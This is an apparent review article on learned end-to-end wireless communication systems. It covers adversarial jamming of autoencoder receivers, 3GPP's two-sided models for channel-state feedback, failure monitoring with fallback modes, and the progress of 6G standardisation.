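An attacker can cause more errors than random noise would by transmitting a signal that exploits the receiver's weaknesses. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) simulated short autoencoders and showed that a small, carefully chosen disturbance can raise the BLER by orders of magnitude, more than random jamming of the same power. The Hamming code with BPSK and maximum likelihood decoding had about the same BLER under the attack as under jamming. It was also more robust than the autoencoder, although the two perform about equally well without interference.

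*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) still reports substantial losses of reliability under attack. Confining learning to the receiver does not remove the risk, since Saini and colleagues found in simulations that neural receivers for ordinary 5G signals are also vulnerable to small disturbances.

Sadeghi and Larsson suggested including such disturbances in training, but warned that this can make the system worse on undisturbed signals and may not protect it against a different disturbance. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) proposes an early defence for autoencoders. The effect of Le and colleagues' robustness training can be certified, not only tested against known attacks. But *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*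 (2026) cautions that the assumptions behind such certificates rarely hold across a whole wireless system, where transmit power, bandwidth and timing limit an attacker, rather than a mathematical measure of distance. It suggests linking the certificates to rules for falling back to another mode.

### Two makers, one trained system

A mobile standard specifies exactly what a transmitter must send and mostly leaves the design of the receiver to its maker. A company can therefore put a neural network into its receiver without needing other companies' agreement. Joint training of the transmitter and receiver does not fit this arrangement, because one company usually makes the phone and another the base station, and neither wants to reveal its design.

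3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, has worked on this problem for channel reporting, a narrower task than sending data. A base station with many antennas needs to know the channel to each phone in order to aim its signal. The phone measures the channel, compresses the result and sends it back. In the learned version, which 3GPP calls a two-sided model, one neural network in the phone compresses the measurement and another in the base station reconstructs it. The pair has the structure of an autoencoder, but the compressed report can travel over a conventional coded link, so a bad reconstruction makes the base station aim poorly, which slows the connection but need not break it.

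3GPP's studies distinguish three ways of training the pair:

| Option | How the networks train | What the makers exchange | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | one company trains both networks together | a finished network | reveals the design and weights |
| Type 2 | both networks train together, each at its own company | signals and gradients at every step | heavy traffic, and gradients leak information |
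| Type 3 | each company trains its own network separately | typically a dataset | may perform worse |

In a simulation of Type 2 training by Oh and colleagues, the phone's maker could use the gradients it received to reconstruct the leaked output of the other company's network with an error of about 3.5% of the signal power. According to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), 3GPP gave Type 2 low priority in its Release 19 studies and concentrated on Type 3 and its variants. Academic research has mostly used Type 1, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding with Compression for Enhanced Channel State Feedback* (2026) notes, though more studies now try Type 3.

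Sources disagree about how much separate training reduces performance. Oh and colleagues, citing 3GPP's work, write that the loss is substantial. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025) reports almost no loss in a test with data from a hardware testbed. In that test, the phone's maker trained a complete pair of networks on its own and sent Nokia, the base station's maker, a dataset produced with its encoder. Nokia then trained its own decoder. At 28-fold compression, the accuracy was virtually the same as the original pair's. A single decoder that served two different encoders was only marginally worse.

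The difference is probably what the makers share. In the Nokia test, one company had already trained the encoder and decoder jointly, and the dataset gave the second company the correct signal for every example. Learning a decoder for a fixed encoder is then an ordinary supervised problem, much like the tasks that became easy once the network received intermediate labels. If each company trained its network without such a dataset, nothing would make the two networks compatible.

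Oh and colleagues propose another way to adjust the pair without sharing gradients. Both companies change their weights slightly at random, compare the loss before and after, and step in the better direction. The base station's maker returns only the change in the loss, a single number. The method matched Type 2 when the pair had already trained on one cell and needed to adapt to another, even though it is a form of simultaneous perturbation, which might be expected to fail on large networks. It also cut the data the base station returned by a factor of more than 15,000. The adaptation result does not show whether the method could train a pair from scratch.

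### Monitoring and fallback

Since no test can cover every channel, an operator also needs to notice failures in service and switch to a safer mode. Mobile networks make failures in data transmission easier to notice, because each block carries a checksum that shows whether the receiver decoded it correctly. Suppose a link normally loses 10% of its blocks on the first attempt and a change in the channel raises this to 50%. A rule that switches modes when at least 7 of the last 20 blocks have failed would act within 10 milliseconds in 94% of such cases. It would give a false alarm in about 0.2% of 20-block windows under normal conditions.

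Monitoring is far less effective for rare errors. If the BLER rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the first additional error appears after about 50 seconds of continuous traffic, and confirming the change takes several minutes. The phone may have moved to a different channel by then. Fallback therefore protects against a collapse like the one Sagduyu and Erpek observed, but not against a low error floor.

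Channel feedback has no equivalent of a checksum, because the base station does not know the true channel and the phone does not know what the base station reconstructed. To check the reconstruction, one of them needs additional information, such as an occasional uncompressed report or a copy of the other side's network. 3GPP's work plan therefore includes a procedure for monitoring performance and identifiers to ensure that the phone and the base station use matching networks.

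The same equipment also needs a fallback mode. Oh and colleagues built a base station that can receive both ordinary 5G signals and pilot-free signals from a jointly trained transmitter, and ran internet traffic over it. The conventional path is unchanged, and the learned mode still uses the standard error-correcting decoder. The base station picks a mode according to what the phone supports. Switching modes when a monitor detects a failure would be an additional step.

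On a standard model of a rural channel, the learned mode achieved more than four times the throughput of conventional 5G at low SNR. The 5G baseline used a conventional receiver with pilots. Because the comparison did not include a neural receiver for ordinary 5G signals, it does not show how much of the gain required joint training.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

3GPP finished the second phase of its study of AI for the 5G air interface in September 2025, according to its *Status Report to TSG* (2025). Two-sided channel feedback then moved from study to specification in 3GPP's Release 20, which also contains the first studies for 6G.

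3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model*, a discussion document from February 2026, lists the options for cooperation between companies, none of which requires them to train together. 3GPP could fully specify a reference model, so that every company trains against the same partner network. It could also standardise the structure of the phone's encoder and let companies exchange its parameters, or standardise a dataset format and let them exchange datasets.

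The same document shows how many details two companies must agree on before their networks can work together. Futurewei reported that compressing groups of numbers jointly gave about 4% better accuracy than rounding each number separately. OPPO and Spreadtrum wanted to support only separate rounding, while Huawei was open to both. MediaTek found that using one model to produce reports of two sizes lowered accuracy by 1.6% to 2.1% compared with separate models. In May 2026, 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for [119][214] NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) still listed the size and make-up of the dataset for developing the model as an open issue.

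3GPP approved its study of 6G service requirements in March 2026, and its webinar slides list AI among the study's most heated topics (3GPP, 2026). In Singapore in June, it set the timeline for Release 21, the first release with official 6G standards (Chen, 2026, *3GPP sets 6G Release 21 timeline*). In *Building the 6G standard*, Qualcomm (2026) expects the choice of features to become firm in 2027 and 2028 and the requirements to stabilise into 2029.

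Qualcomm also writes that 6G will build directly on 5G, with specific improvements where they bring measurable gains, rather than a "wholesale reinvention of the air interface". Qualcomm is a vendor with its own interests, but Tomás (2026) reports in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says* that the analyst Téral also expects 6G to be evolutionary. Cheng and colleagues list end-to-end learning with autoencoders and transmission without pilots among the ideas under discussion for Release 20. These ideas are still far from being specified, and a fully learned transmitter and receiver in the first 6G release looks unlikely.

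### Both ends, or only the receiver?

Researchers who expect learned air interfaces to reach the market can point to working hardware. Oh and colleagues used a platform from DeepSig for their base station. Timothy O'Shea, who proposed the communication autoencoder with Hoydis, works at the company. Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* reports a 34.7% gain over the standard channel feedback method in an over-the-air test with a 256-port radio, without tuning for the site. The encoder is small enough for a phone, and Samsung says it could not have trained the encoder without a special two-phase method. Training difficulties therefore affect industrial systems too, and a suitable training method can overcome them.

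Others prefer to keep learning on one side of the link. *Large and Small Model Collaboration for Air Interface* (2025) has the phone compress its channel report with a fixed random projection and uses a neural network only at the base station, explicitly to avoid the problems of cooperation between makers. Elfikky and colleagues review end-to-end learning favourably but say that model-based methods remain essential because they are interpretable and reliable. Ye and colleagues argue that the long-term impact of learned components depends on clear roles, interoperable interfaces and well-understood limits, not just on larger models.

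There are strong practical reasons to learn only the receiver. A maker can replace a neural receiver, or switch it off, without changing the signal or asking another company. In published comparisons that separate the receiver's gains from the transmitter's, much of the improvement comes from the receiver. But learning only the receiver gives up the throughput that Cheng and colleagues gained by removing pilots and the cyclic prefix, because removing them requires a learned constellation.

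But after training, their transmitter is a list of constellation points rather than a neural network, and a standard could print that list as a table, as it does for QAM today. Every maker could then train its own receiver for the same points without exchanging weights or gradients. Anyone could also calculate the distances between the points. The neural receivers would still need long tests and a conventional fallback mode. That mode would need pilots, so the system would have to be able to switch them back on.
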